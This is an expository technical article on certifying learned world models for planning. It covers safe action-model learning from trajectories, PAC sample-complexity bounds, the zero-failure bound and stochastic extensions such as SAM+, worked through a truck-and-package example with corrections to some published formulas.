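# Certifying the safety of learned world models from finite observation

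## What it means to certify a learned model of an environment

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Planning software needs such a model to search for a sequence of actions that is predicted to reach its goal, so its plans can only be as good as the model's predictions. Engineers have long written world models by hand, as rules, but this is hard to do. A model can instead be learned from a record of what happened when a person or a machine acted in the environment. Such a record is finite and rarely covers every situation that can arise. Certifying a learned model means giving a checkable statement that it has some property, such as that plans made with it will run, together with the assumptions on which the statement depends.

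When failure is tolerable, an agent doesn't need a certificate because it can try something, fail, and correct its model. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider cases where this is impossible, such as tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a patient's body and lack the computing power to make a new plan when the old one fails. Such an agent cannot experiment, so everything it knows about its actions has to come from records of earlier, successful runs.

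### A truck, a package and three places

Stern and Juba illustrate the problem with a delivery world small enough to write out in full. One variable records whether the truck is at A, B or C. Another records whether the package is at A, at B, at C or on the truck. A state is one value for each variable, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 states. The truck can drive between any two places and can pick up or unload the package at each of them, which makes 12 actions.

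Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, the facts it makes true. Driving from A to B has the precondition that the truck is at A and the effect that the truck is at B. Picking up the package at B has the preconditions that the truck and the package are both at B, and the effect that the package is on the truck. An action is applicable in a state when its preconditions hold there. An action model specifies the preconditions and effects of every action. Many later papers split the variables into yes-or-no facts, such as "the truck is at A", which they call fluents. A literal is a fluent or its negation.

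A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and the actions between them. Stern and Juba's first one runs as follows.

| Truck | Package | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | drive from A to B |
| B | B | pick up at B |
| B | on the truck | drive from B to C |
| C | on the truck | unload at C |
| C | C | (end) |

A learner given only this trajectory has no evidence that any action can fail, because every action in it succeeded. The learner might conclude that picking up at B requires only that the package is at B, which is consistent with the trajectory. Suppose it gets the other eleven actions right. If the truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package on the truck, the shortest plan under this model is the single action of picking up at B. That plan fails because the truck is at A. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and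 colleagues, 2024) calls such a model permissive, meaning that it allows plans that cannot run in the real environment, or that run but miss the goal.

A cautious learner errs the other way, by keeping as a precondition every fact that held each time the action ran. From the one trajectory, it would infer that driving from A to B requires the truck to be at A and the package to be at B, because the package happened to be at B during that drive. If the package is at A instead and the goal is only to get the truck to B, one drive would be enough, but the cautious model yields no plan. In Stern and Juba's example, a second trajectory removes these needless conditions from the drives.

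The models can be compared exactly by counting their transitions, each of which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. The true model has 30: six drives, each possible wherever the package is (24), plus three pick-ups and three unloadings, each possible in exactly one state. The permissive model has those 30 and two false ones, picking up the package at B with the truck at A or at C. The cautious model has only the four in the table. One more recorded drive from A to B, with the package anywhere but at B, would raise the cautious model's total to seven.

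Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, define soundness and completeness on these sets. A model is sound if it allows only true transitions and complete if it allows all of them. The permissive model above is therefore complete but unsound, and the cautious one is sound but incomplete. Every plan from a sound model works in the real environment. Every plan that works there is also a plan in a complete model, so if a complete model yields no plan, none exists. Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, count a learned model as equivalent to the true one when it is both sound and complete, even if its rules are written differently. Stern and Juba, and researchers who build on their work, call sound models "safe".

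Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Aineto and Scala point out that a model in which every action requires every fact and its negation is sound, because it allows no actions. A finite record cannot generally guarantee full completeness, because an action that never occurs in the record might do anything. Stern and Juba settle for approximate completeness, meaning that the model fails to yield a plan for at most a small share of the solvable problems drawn from a given distribution.

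### What a sound plan delivers, and why it can still do harm

A sound model guarantees three things about a plan: each action can run when its turn comes, the predicted states are the ones that occur, and the goal holds at the end. Stern and Juba's definition of a safe model requires only the first two, for each action. The third follows because the plan then ends in the predicted final state, and the planner chose a plan whose predicted final state satisfies the goal.

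With an unsound model, a plan can run and reach its goal even though the state the model predicted does not occur. The package was on the truck after the recorded drive from B to C, so a careless learner could list "package on the truck" among the effects of that drive, with "truck at B" as its only precondition. Nothing in the trajectory contradicts this. If the truck starts at B and the package at A, the drive to C still runs, but the package stays at A instead of being on the truck as predicted. A later step that unloads the package at C cannot run. If the goal was only to bring the truck to C, the goal still holds, and a tester who checked only the goal would pass the model.

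A model with these properties can still lead to harmful plans. Suppose the package holds a vaccine that spoils in the heat. No variable records temperature or spoilage, so the model can be sound even if every delivery ruins the vaccine. Adding a variable for the vaccine's condition lets the model predict the spoilage correctly, but the planner will still return the plan because the goal "package at C" does not exclude a spoiled package.

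Mordoch and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "safety" has other meanings. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, it often means keeping some measure of the state above a threshold. They defend their usage partly on the ground that a sound model lets a planner enforce ordinary safety rules that will then hold in execution. That seems right, but someone has to supply the rules, and their own example overlooks this. In the example, a flu medicine causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type, and they write that a safe model would never permit giving it to such patients. But the true model is sound with respect to itself, and it permits giving the medicine and predicts the reaction. Keeping the medicine from these patients requires a goal or constraint that excludes the reaction.

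*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for evaluating deployed AI systems that has not yet been empirically validated, distinguishes failure from harm. Safeguards can stop a failure before it hurts anyone, and intended behaviour or misuse can cause harm without a failure. For harm that results from failures, Srivastava writes the expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm. A sound model lowers the probability of failure but does not reduce harm that occurs without failure, which the formula excludes. An earlier version of the formula, by Srivastava and Sah, assumed that harm requires failure. Only under that assumption would a proof that plans never fail also prove that they never cause harm.

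### Determinism, chance and sampling

The truck world is deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. One successful drive from A to B with the package at A therefore proves that the drive does not need the package at B. On an icy road, the same drive might succeed nine times in ten. The standard description of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. The truck world is an MDP whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, and Reiter and colleagues describe classical planning as finding plans in very large deterministic MDPs. When the probability of success is between 0 and 1, one successful drive shows only that success is possible.

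Stern and Juba study uncertainty from a different source. Their world is deterministic, but the planner does not know its rules, and nobody knows which problems will come next. They assume that recorded and future problems, each with a start, a goal and a trajectory that solves it, are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Such draws are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The distribution can be anything, and the learner need not know it. The trajectories may come from a human expert or a sophisticated planning program.

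Under that assumption, one can prove "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees that the error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ over the data. Here ε is the tolerated share of solvable problems for which the planner finds no plan, and δ is the tolerated chance that the data are too unrepresentative to achieve this, for example because a common kind of order never appeared in the record. The sample complexity is the number of observations that suffices, or is necessary, for a chosen ε and δ.

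This ε does not include plans that fail in execution. In Stern and Juba's task, the planner must return a plan that works or, rarely, return nothing. Independent sampling supports the claim that it will usually find a plan. The claim that any plan it finds will work relies on determinism, full observation and unchanged dynamics, and would hold even if the recorded problems were very unrepresentative.

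### The zero-failure bound

The simplest finite-sample guarantee needs no action model at all. Take any system, fix it, run it on n independent trials and suppose that none fails. Let p be the unknown probability that a trial fails. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were larger than some ε, that probability would be less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn),

and the right-hand side equals δ when ε = ln(1/δ)/n. So a system whose failure probability exceeded ln(1/δ)/n would have produced a clean record with probability less than δ. In that sense one can conclude from a clean record, with confidence 1−δ, that

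p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

At δ = 0.05 the numerator is ln 20, or about 3. The bound is therefore 0.03 for n = 100, about one failure in 33 trials, and 0.0003 for n = 10,000, about one in 3,300. The exact bound, 1 − δ^(1/n), is 0.0295 for n = 100 and also rounds to 0.0003 for n = 10,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. The same arithmetic applies to miles driven without a crash, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on it for tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from AI models.

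The number of clean trials needed depends much more on the failure-rate bound ε than on the confidence level 1 − δ. Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the number by only 2.3. Tightening ε from 1% to 0.1%, at δ = 0.05, raises it from 299 to 2,995, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. Kaur gives a related figure for telling two failure rates apart. A clean run of 520 trials is 0.77 times as probable for a system that fails once in 1,000 trials as for one that fails once in 2,000, so it hardly favours the better system.

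Kaur also lists two conditions that a large n does not guarantee. The test inputs must represent those of deployment, and success on them must carry over to cases outside the test. The trials should also be fresh, because the derivation assumes the system was fixed before they began. It no longer applies if developers chose the model because it did well on the same cases.

For the truck, after one successful trajectory (n = 1), the exact bound at δ = 0.05 is 0.95, which is almost no guarantee. The cautious model learned from that same trajectory is still sound, with no ε or δ, because it also relies on assumptions about the environment.

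### The assumptions behind a certificate

Certificates for learned models rest on some or all of the following.

- The right class of models. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, assume deterministic effects and preconditions that are plain lists of facts, all of which must hold. Suppose instead that the truck runs on either fuel or a battery, and that the record holds one drive with a full tank and a flat battery and another with an empty tank and a charged battery. The cautious learner strikes out both conditions, since neither held both times, and its model then allows driving with neither. Aineto and Scala's algorithm keeps track of all the models in the class that fit the data; if none is left, the data are noisy or the class is wrong. Here that alarm would need a recorded failure, an attempt to drive with neither fuel nor charge, and many datasets contain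 only successes.
- Full and noise-free observation. The cautious learner deletes a precondition the first time the record shows the action succeeding without it, so one sensor error can delete a real one. A missing variable is harder to catch. If nothing records fuel, and the tank was never empty while the data came in, the model allows driving on an empty tank and no observation contradicts it. Juba and colleagues consider complete observation reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors.
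- Unchanged dynamics. If the bridge between B and C closes after the last recording, the trajectory in the table remains a correct account of the past, and the model learned from it is unsound.
- I.i.d. problems. If the depot starts sending packages from C, which the record never covered, the cautious model will often yield no plan. The plans it does yield still work.

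## Proofs for deterministic, fully observed environments

Stern and Juba prove that every plan made with the model of the cautious learner from the truck example works. This proof involves no probability and holds for any amount of data. They also prove that, if problems are i.i.d., the model yields a plan for most solvable problems after enough trajectories, and they give a sufficient number.

### The learning rules

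The learner cuts each trajectory into steps. A step consists of an action, the state before it (the pre-state) and the state after it (the post-state). For each action, the learner starts with every literal as a precondition and with no effects. These starting preconditions contradict one another, since they include both "the truck is at A" and "the truck is not at A", so no plan can use the action yet. Two rules then revise the model at each recorded step:

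- If a literal is false in the pre-state, delete it from the action's preconditions.
- If a literal is false in the pre-state and true in the post-state, add it to the action's effects.

The deletion is correct because the action has just succeeded without that literal. The addition is correct because, in this theory, only actions change the state. Juba and colleagues also give the rule that a literal false in a post-state cannot be an effect. This rule is unnecessary here because the learner lists only effects that it has observed.

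One pass through the record is enough, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. An action's preconditions are the literals that held every time it ran, and its effects are all the changes it made. In the truck's table, the pick-up at B ran once, with the truck and the package both at B. Those two facts become its preconditions, and "the package is on the truck" becomes its effect.

Each learned list can be wrong in only one way. Some or all of the learned preconditions may be unnecessary, because a record of successes never shows that a fact was required. The learned effects may be incomplete, because an effect can't be observed if the fact was already true before the action. Unnecessary preconditions only make the model more restrictive. A missing effect looks more dangerous, since a plan could lead to a state that the model did not predict.

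### Why every plan works

An action can run in any state where its learned preconditions hold. The learner deleted only literals that were not true preconditions, so the learned preconditions still include all the true ones, which therefore hold too.

The predicted next state is also correct. Every learned effect is a true effect, because the data show the action causing it. The learner can miss a true effect only if it never appeared as a change. Suppose that driving from A to B switches on the headlights, and that the learner has missed this. The headlights were on after every recorded drive. They were also on before every recorded drive, because otherwise the data would have shown the change and the learner would have added the effect. The learner therefore never deleted "the headlights are on" from the preconditions. The model allows this drive only when the headlights are already on,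 so the missing effect makes no difference to the next state. The drawback is that the planner cannot use the drive when the headlights are off.

So each step of a plan leads to the state from which the planner chose the next one, and the plan reaches its goal.

The proof doesn't depend on how the trajectories were collected, as long as every record in them is true. It holds for a single trajectory, for ten thousand near-copies of one delivery, and for a collection chosen to mislead the learner. A bad collection makes the model yield fewer plans. With no trajectories, the model has no usable actions, and the theorem still holds because the model yields no plans that could fail.

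The proof depends on all the other assumptions too. Deleting a literal after one success is valid only if preconditions are a plain list of facts, the sensors are accurate and the dynamics stay the same. The headlights argument requires an effect to occur every time the action runs, so it fails for conditional effects, which occur only in some states. Mordoch and colleagues prove that learning useful safe models with such effects can take exponentially many samples.

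### No safe model can allow more

From the table alone, even a cleverer learner could not justify dropping the cautious model's condition that the package must be at B when the truck drives from A to B. The depot at B might have a gate that opens only when a package is waiting for collection. That world fits the table, and in it the drive fails whenever the package is elsewhere. A person would drop the condition at once, but only by relying on knowledge about trucks that is not in the table.

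The same argument works in general. If the cautious model forbids an action in some state, then some literal that was true every time the action ran is false in that state. That literal could be a real precondition of the action and still be consistent with the whole record, so the record alone cannot show that the action would succeed.

Juba and colleagues state as a theorem that the learned model is at least as strong as any safe model consistent with the trajectories, where a stronger model allows more. They define "safe" relative to the real model. Read literally, this usually makes the real model a counterexample, because it is safe relative to itself, fits the trajectories and allows more than the learned model. The theorem holds if "safe" means safe relative to every model that fits the trajectories, which is all a learner could establish.

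Aineto and Scala use this definition and prove that the cautious model's transitions are exactly those shared by all models that fit the record. The soundness argument applies to any model that fits the record, so every transition of the cautious model belongs to all of them. The cautious model itself fits the record, so it must contain any transition that all fitting models share.

### How many trajectories are enough

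Soundness would be worth little if the model almost never yielded a plan. Stern and Juba's second theorem guarantees approximate completeness for i.i.d. problems when the number m of recorded trajectories satisfies

m ≥ (2 ln d)·|A|/ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)).

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables, and d is the largest number of values any variable can take. As before, ε is the tolerated share of solvable problems left without a plan, and δ is the tolerated chance of drawing misleading data. The required number grows in proportion to 1/ε, slightly faster than in proportion to |A|, and only logarithmically in 1/δ.

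To see why this is enough, consider a trajectory that solves a new problem but is not given to the planner. If the learned model allows every step of this trajectory, the planner has at least one plan to find. The model can block the trajectory by lacking one of its actions or by listing an unnecessary precondition that is false at one of its steps. The proof limits each of these failures to at most a fraction ε/2 of problems.

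For missing actions, call an action useful if it appears in at least a share ε/(2|A|) of trajectories. The other actions, of which there are at most |A|, appear in at most ε/2 of trajectories all together, so the proof can ignore them. A given useful action is absent from all m recorded trajectories with probability at most

(1 − ε/(2|A|))^m ≤ e^(−εm/(2|A|)),

which is the inequality behind the zero-failure bound. The theorem's m makes this at most δ/(2|A|). The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Summing over at most |A| useful actions gives a chance of at most δ/2 that any of them is missing.

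Needless preconditions make a set of precondition lists, one per action, too restrictive if more than ε/2 of trajectories use a useful action in a state where its list forbids it. The learner deletes a precondition when a recorded trajectory violates it, so it can end up with a given set of this kind only if none of the m recorded trajectories contains a useful action that the set forbids. The probability of that is at most (1 − ε/2)^m ≤ e^(−εm/2). By the union bound, the probability of ending up with any such set is at most this bound times the number of possible sets. That number is exponential in |A|·|X|, but the bound shrinks exponentially in m, so an m proportional to |A|·|X| is enough to bring the product below δ/2.

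The proof assumes i.i.d. trajectories because the powers of m require independence and the new problem must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The steps within a trajectory can depend on one another in any way.

The published proof contains a small counting error. It uses d^|X| as the number of possible precondition lists per action, which assumes that every list gives a value to every variable. A list can also leave variables out, so the correct number is (d + 1)^|X|. The conclusion still holds if ln(d + 1) replaces ln d in the formula, which raises the required number by a little under 60% for two-valued variables and by less when d is larger. The printed formula often gives a large enough number despite the error. With twelve actions, two-valued variables and δ = 0.05, it does so for up to 14 variables.

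For the truck world, |A| = 12, |X| = 2 and d = 4. At ε = δ = 5%, the printed formula requires about 7,260 trajectories, a huge number for a world with 12 states and 30 transitions. The bound is easily loose enough here to make up for the error in the formula. Even with that many trajectories, the learner can miss any action that appears in fewer than one trajectory in 480 and still meet the guarantee.

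### One rule for every truck and place

Part of the trouble is that the learner treats the six drives as unrelated actions, so it learns nothing about driving from B to C when it sees a drive from A to B. Juba and colleagues instead use actions with parameters, which they call lifted actions. A single action, "move", has a truck, an origin and a destination as its parameters. Its possible preconditions are facts about those three things, such as "the truck is at the origin". The two learning rules stay the same, but the learner now uses each recorded step to learn about "move" in general.

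In the truck example, the trajectory in the table contains moves as well as one loading and one unloading. The original learner gets a model with 4 of the 30 true transitions from this trajectory, while the lifted learner gets all 30. The needless condition about the package is not a candidate for the lifted learner because "move" has no package among its parameters.

Both learners use the same record, so that gain comes from the lifted learner's added assumption that all places work alike and that a drive depends only on the objects it names. If the depot at B does have a gate that opens only for a waiting package, the assumption is false, and the lifted model will produce plans that fail at the gate, which the cautious model's odd precondition would have ruled out.

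The proof of soundness also requires what Juba and colleagues call injective action binding, which means that each parameter of an action stands for a different object. Suppose an action "inspect" takes two trucks, and the record shows it once, with the same truck in both roles, after which that truck is marked as checked. The learner cannot tell whether "inspect" checks the first truck, the second or both. If a later inspection with two different trucks leaves the second truck unchecked, the learner can conclude that "inspect" checks only the first.

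Juba and colleagues extend the algorithm to such cases. Until the doubt is resolved, the extended algorithm allows the action only where the outcome is certain, for example when one truck again fills both roles or when both trucks already count as checked. It is still sound and still allows everything the record can justify. But writing its model out for an ordinary planner can require exponentially many extra actions.

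Under injective binding, the number of trajectories that is enough becomes

m ≥ (1/ε)·(2 ln 3 · S + ln(1/δ)).

S is the number of ways to fill a fluent's parameters with an action's parameters of the right type, added up over every pair of a fluent and an action. "The truck is at a place" fits "move" in two ways, with the origin or the destination, and fits loading and unloading in one way each. "The package is on the truck" does not fit "move", which has no package parameter, and fits the other two in one way each. So S = 6. The 3 is there because a list can contain each of these facts, its negation or neither. The 2017 count left out "neither". The 2 covers preconditions and effects. At ε = δ = 5%, the result is 20 × (2 × 1.0986 × 6 + 2.996) ≈ 323.6, which rounds up to the 324 trajectories that Juba and colleagues report.

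Their figure of 324 seems to leave out the package's location, which loading also depends on and which their own table of actions includes. Counting the location as a separate fluent adds one way each for loading and unloading, which makes S = 8 and the figure 412.

Lifting accounts for only part of the drop from 7,260, because the newer proof is also tighter. It treats an action that never appeared as one whose preconditions can never hold, so it needs no separate argument about useful actions. The same reasoning works for the original twelve actions. A precondition list can fix the truck's place in three ways or leave it open, and can fix the package's place in four ways or leave it open, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 lists. Adding the "never" option gives 21 per action. The requirement is then (12 ln 21 + ln 20)/0.05, or 791 trajectories.

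The advantage of lifting shows when the world grows. With ten places there are 90 drives, 10 pick-ups and 10 unloadings.

| Bound at ε = δ = 5% | Three places | Ten places |
|---|---|---|
| Printed 2017 formula, separate actions | about 7,260 | about 149,000 |
| Newer style of proof, separate actions | 791 | about 10,800 |
| Lifted actions, S = 8 | 412 | 412 |

These are all worst-case numbers that hold for every distribution, before anyone has seen a trajectory. In experiments on standard planning domains, Juba and colleagues' learner recovered the true model from one or two trajectories.

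### What "no plan found" means

The theorem guarantees a plan for most solvable problems, but it doesn't give the probability that a plan exists when the user gets none. That probability depends on what fraction of problems are solvable.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 problems are solvable and that the planner finds no plan for 45 of those 900, the full 5% that the guarantee allows. It also finds no plan for the 100 unsolvable problems, since a sound model cannot yield a plan where none exists. So 45 of its 145 "no plan" results, about 31%, are wrong. If every problem were solvable, every "no plan" result would be wrong, however small ε was.

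In general, if a share μ of problems is solvable, the share of wrong "no plan" answers is at most εμ/(1 − (1 − ε)μ). To keep it below some limit γ, one needs

ε ≤ γ(1 − μ)/(μ(1 − γ)).

Stern and Juba print 1 + γ where the algebra gives 1 − γ. The printed condition is stricter, so anyone who follows it still gets the guarantee but collects more data than necessary. With μ = 90% and γ = 5%, the correct limit on ε is 0.58% and the printed one is 0.53%. By the 2017 formula, the correct limit requires about 62,000 truck trajectories and the printed one about 69,000.

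The guarantee also depends on the person or program whose solutions were recorded as trajectories, because problems that this source could not solve never enter the record. Stern and Juba point out that the guarantee is therefore limited to handling most of the problems that the source can solve, and does not extend to harder ones.

### The truth between two models

With only a sound model, a planner cannot distinguish an impossible problem from one it has not learned enough to solve. Aineto and Scala add a second model that sometimes lets the planner tell them apart. They use Tom Mitchell's idea of a version space, the set of all models that fit the record. This set is too large to list, so for each action they store only the most and least restrictive preconditions that fit, and the smallest and largest sets of effects.

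The cautious model combines the most restrictive preconditions with the smallest effects. A complete model, at the other extreme, allows any transition that at least one model fitting the record allows. The true model also fits the record, so it must lie between these two.

The complete model has to allow strange possibilities that the record does not rule out. The package was at B throughout the single recorded drive from A to B, so this drive might always put the package at B, wherever it was before. The complete model therefore gives the drive two possible outcomes when the package is elsewhere, since the package may either stay where it is or end up at B. Ordinary action models cannot express this, so Aineto and Scala use non-deterministic ones, in which an action can have several outcomes and several alternative lists of preconditions.

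A planner with both models has three possible answers. If the sound model yields a plan, the plan works. If the complete model yields none, no plan exists. Otherwise, the record is insufficient to tell whether a plan exists. None of this involves ε or δ. Such a planner would separate the 145 "no plan" answers above into cases where no plan exists and cases the record leaves undecided. However, the complete model cannot rule anything out until the record is fairly rich. An action missing from the record might do anything, so the complete model must include the possibility that it reaches the goal in a single step.

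A failed attempt leaves the sound model unchanged but narrows the complete one, because some precondition must have been false. Suppose the truck is at A, the package is at B, and an attempt to pick up the package at B fails. The learned preconditions are "truck at B" and "package at B". Only "truck at B" was false, so it must be a true precondition. If the package had been at C instead, either condition could have explained the failure, and the complete model would have kept both explanations.

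When the most and least restrictive preconditions coincide, they are the true ones, and the learner can detect this. A particular record can therefore establish the exact preconditions, even though, as Stern and Juba remark, no finite number of trajectories guarantees an exact model in general. The record must include failures, because successes never prove that a precondition is necessary. Each true precondition needs a failed attempt in which it was the only learned precondition not met. The truck world, described by its two variables, needs 18 such failures: one for each drive and two for each pick-up and unloading.

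The effects may also never be settled. The truck is at B before and after every pick-up there, so we can't tell from any record whether "truck at B" is an effect of picking up at B. But Aineto and Scala prove that, under the cautious preconditions, all sets of effects that fit the record predict the same next states.

When no model fits the record, a variable may be missing, and a system can respond by inventing one. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for robots that perceive through a camera. It looks for a success and a failure of the same skill that its current model cannot tell apart, then uses a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, to propose a new fact that distinguishes the two cases. The foundation model also judges from images whether the fact holds. Because these judgements can be wrong, the system scores each proposal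 against all the recorded data and discards rare effects as noise. This is sensible engineering, but the proof for the cautious learner would no longer hold, because one misread image can delete a true precondition and an effect discarded as noise can still occur.

### Learning by failing

A learner that can tolerate some failures can be optimistic instead of cautious. *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* (Walsh and Littman, 2008) studied this approach, which Stern and Juba describe as making optimistic assumptions about preconditions and effects to find out where the model is wrong. In the truck world, an optimistic learner might try to pick up the package at B while the truck is still at A. The attempt fails, and the learner finds out that the truck's position matters. The guarantee in such work is a limit on the number of failed interactions before the planner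 becomes sound and complete.

That number can be very large. Walsh and Littman show that a learner cannot learn general actions of this kind efficiently from its own raw experience alone. For example, if a door opens for only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) settings of 20 switches, each failed attempt rules out just one setting. Learning becomes efficient if preconditions are short. If the door depends on only two of the switches, there are just 760 combinations to consider. Mehta and colleagues, who also study how to limit mistakes and planning attempts, restate the result for actions with a constant number of preconditions, where the number of mistaken plan predictions is at most polynomial.

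Walsh and Littman's other remedy is a teacher who supplies a solution on demand. A single record of the door opening shows a setting that works, which a million failed attempts might not reveal. Stern and Juba's learner has this kind of help from the start because its whole record consists of successful runs, which is a large part of why it can do without experiments.

The two kinds of guarantee suit different situations. A limit on mistakes bounds the total number of plans that will fail, but any plan made before the learner has finished could be one of them. This may be a good trade-off for a warehouse robot that can back up and try again, since the learner ends with a model that is complete as well as sound. Even one failure may be unacceptable for the drug-delivering robot inside a patient.

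## Proofs when effects are random, hidden, conditional or numeric

The cautious learner's plans always work because, in its world, effects never fail to occur, the record shows every fact, effects do not depend on circumstances, and every fact is either true or false. Real environments break these conditions. Tyres burst, sensors drop out, a medicine harms only some patients, and fuel is a quantity. Researchers have extended the theory to each case separately. With hidden facts or conditional effects, plans can remain certain to work, but learning them takes more data. Random effects change the guarantee more, because the claim that a plan will work then also depends on sampling.

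### Why an unseen effect may still be an effect

Suppose each drive from A to B has a 10% chance of puncturing a tyre. The probability that ten recorded drives include no puncture is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. One drive that leaves a sound tyre intact proves only that a puncture is not certain, whereas in a deterministic world it would prove that driving does not cause punctures.

In the deterministic proof, the learned preconditions made missed effects such as the headlights harmless. They do not protect against a puncture that, by chance, never occurred in the recorded drives. The tyres were sound before every one of those drives, so the model allows another drive when the tyres are sound, even though that drive could cause a puncture.

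Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, therefore estimate a range for the probability of each possible effect. Their algorithm, SAM+, keeps the old rule for preconditions, which is still valid. For effects, it counts only the steps in which a literal was false before the action, because a literal that was already true gives no evidence of whether the action would have made it true. Let n be the number of such steps, r the number in which the literal became true, and β the tolerated chance that the range is wrong.

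| How often the literal became true | Range for its probability |
|---|---|
| Every time (r = n) | 1 − ln(1/β)/n to 1 |
| Sometimes | r/n ± √(ln(2/β)/(2n)) |
| Never (r = 0) | 0 to ln(1/β)/n |

SAM+ cuts the ranges off at 0 and 1, and uses the whole range from 0 to 1 if n is zero. The range for "never" is the zero-failure bound, with a change in the literal counted as the failure. The range for "every time" uses the same bound, but counts no change as the failure. The range for "sometimes" comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. Halving the width of this range takes four times as much data, while halving either of the other two takes only twice as much.

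The published condition for the "every time" range seems to contain a misprint. It refers to steps in which the literal was already true, whereas the proof and the table here count steps in which it was false. As written, the condition could treat an effect that occurred once in three attempts as nearly certain.

A model with |A| actions and |F| fluents has 2|F||A| ranges, since each fluent gives two literals. By the union bound, setting β = δ/(2|F||A|) makes all the ranges correct with probability at least 1−δ.

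### The record must now be a fair sample

*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) works through a case in which a robot fetches coffee on a rainy day. Leaving the office without an umbrella makes the robot wet with probability 0.9. In the first small record, it leaves three times without an umbrella and gets wet once. With β = 0.1, the estimated range for that probability is 1/3 ± 0.71, which covers all values from 0 to 1.

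Juba and Stern then suppose that each recorded run occurred 100 times. The margin shrinks to 0.07, which gives a range of about 0.26 to 0.40. This range excludes the true value, 0.9. The problem is the assumed counts rather than the formula, because a robot that gets wet on nine exits in ten would almost never produce them. Juba and Stern remark that equal counts may be unrealistic and switch to 895 wet exits in 1,000. The range is then 0.86 to 0.93, which contains the true value.

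In the deterministic theory, soundness held for any true record, so padding the record with copies did no harm. With random effects, outcomes must enter the record as chance produced them. A company that stored only its successful deliveries would still meet the conditions of the deterministic soundness proof, but it would violate those of SAM+, because trips that ended in a puncture would be missing. SAM+ accepts failed runs, so they needn't be discarded. The choice of which problems to record still doesn't matter for the ranges, provided that people make it before seeing the outcomes.

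SAM+ also assumes that effects are independent. Once the state and action are fixed, whether one literal changes does not affect the probability that another does. If a drive punctures a tyre 10% of the time and loses the package 10% of the time, it does both 1% of the time. Without some assumption of this kind, there are too many probabilities to learn. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 states, so a full description of ten actions requires 10 × 1,024 × 1,023 probabilities, or about 10.5 million. Assuming independent effects reduces this to 200 ranges.

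This assumption can fail even in simple cases. Suppose a drive to B succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the truck at A. "Truck at B" becomes true exactly when "truck at A" becomes false. A model that treats the two changes as independent, each with probability 0.9, gives an 18% chance that the truck ends up in both places or in neither. Juba and Stern suggest treating a small group of linked facts as one variable with several values, which is how the truck world was first described. This requires knowing which facts are linked, and Juba and Stern note that learning the links from data is hard in general.

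### Planning for the worst case

The planner returns a policy, which assigns an action to each state that might arise. A fixed list of actions is not enough because the same action can lead to different states. The SAM+ model represents a set of MDPs, one for every choice of probabilities within the ranges. The planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case success probability across this set.

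Juba and Stern also give a simpler lower bound on this worst case. For each course of events that reaches the goal, they multiply the lowest probabilities the ranges allow, then add the products. If a delivery requires three consecutive drives and each succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the bound is 0.85³, or about 61%. As long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the policy succeeds at least that often.

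Every action in the policy can still be executed when the policy reaches it. This part of the guarantee doesn't involve ε or δ, because it follows from the preconditions, which SAM+ learns as before. But the policy may miss its goal by chance, and the lower bound on its success probability holds only with confidence 1−δ.

Many planners for random effects require single probabilities, not ranges. Juba and Stern therefore also build a model from the midpoints of the ranges, with extra preconditions that block an action where a range is still too wide. They state that a plan's predicted success probability is at most 1 + ε times the true one. As printed, this bound cannot hold, because midpoints give a positive probability even to impossible effects. In the coffee example, the midpoint model gives the robot a 1% chance of acquiring an umbrella by leaving the office without one. The true probability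 is zero, so no multiple of it reaches 1%. The extra preconditions still keep the difference between the two probabilities small, which is enough for the rest of their argument.

### A very large sufficient number

Ranges that are correct but wide would make every policy look hopeless. Juba and Stern's theorem on approximate completeness says how much data prevents this. Suppose the people or programs behind the record solve a share p of the problems drawn from some distribution, in L steps on average. With probability at least 1−2δ over the data, the policy with the best worst case solves new problems from that distribution with probability at least p − ε, if the number m of trajectories satisfies

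m ≥ 4096·|A|²·|F|³·L² / ((1−ε)⁴·ε⁴) · ln(4|F||A|/δ).

For ten actions, ten fluents, ten steps and ε = δ = 0.05, the first factor is about 8.05 × 10¹⁵ and the logarithm is about 8.99, so their product is about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ trajectories. A simulator that produced a million trajectories a second would take about 2,300 years to generate them. The resulting confidence would be 90%, because the theorem allows a failure chance of 2δ.

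The high powers come from multiplying three requirements:

- Errors add up over L steps and |F| facts, so each range must be narrower than about ε/(2|F|L). The "sometimes" range shrinks with the square root of the count, so this takes a number of observations proportional to (|F|L/ε)².
- An observation counts only if the literal was false before the action. In the worst case the proof considers, that happens in a share of only about ε/(|A||F|) of the trajectories that use the action.
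- The action itself may appear in a share of only about ε/|A| of all trajectories.

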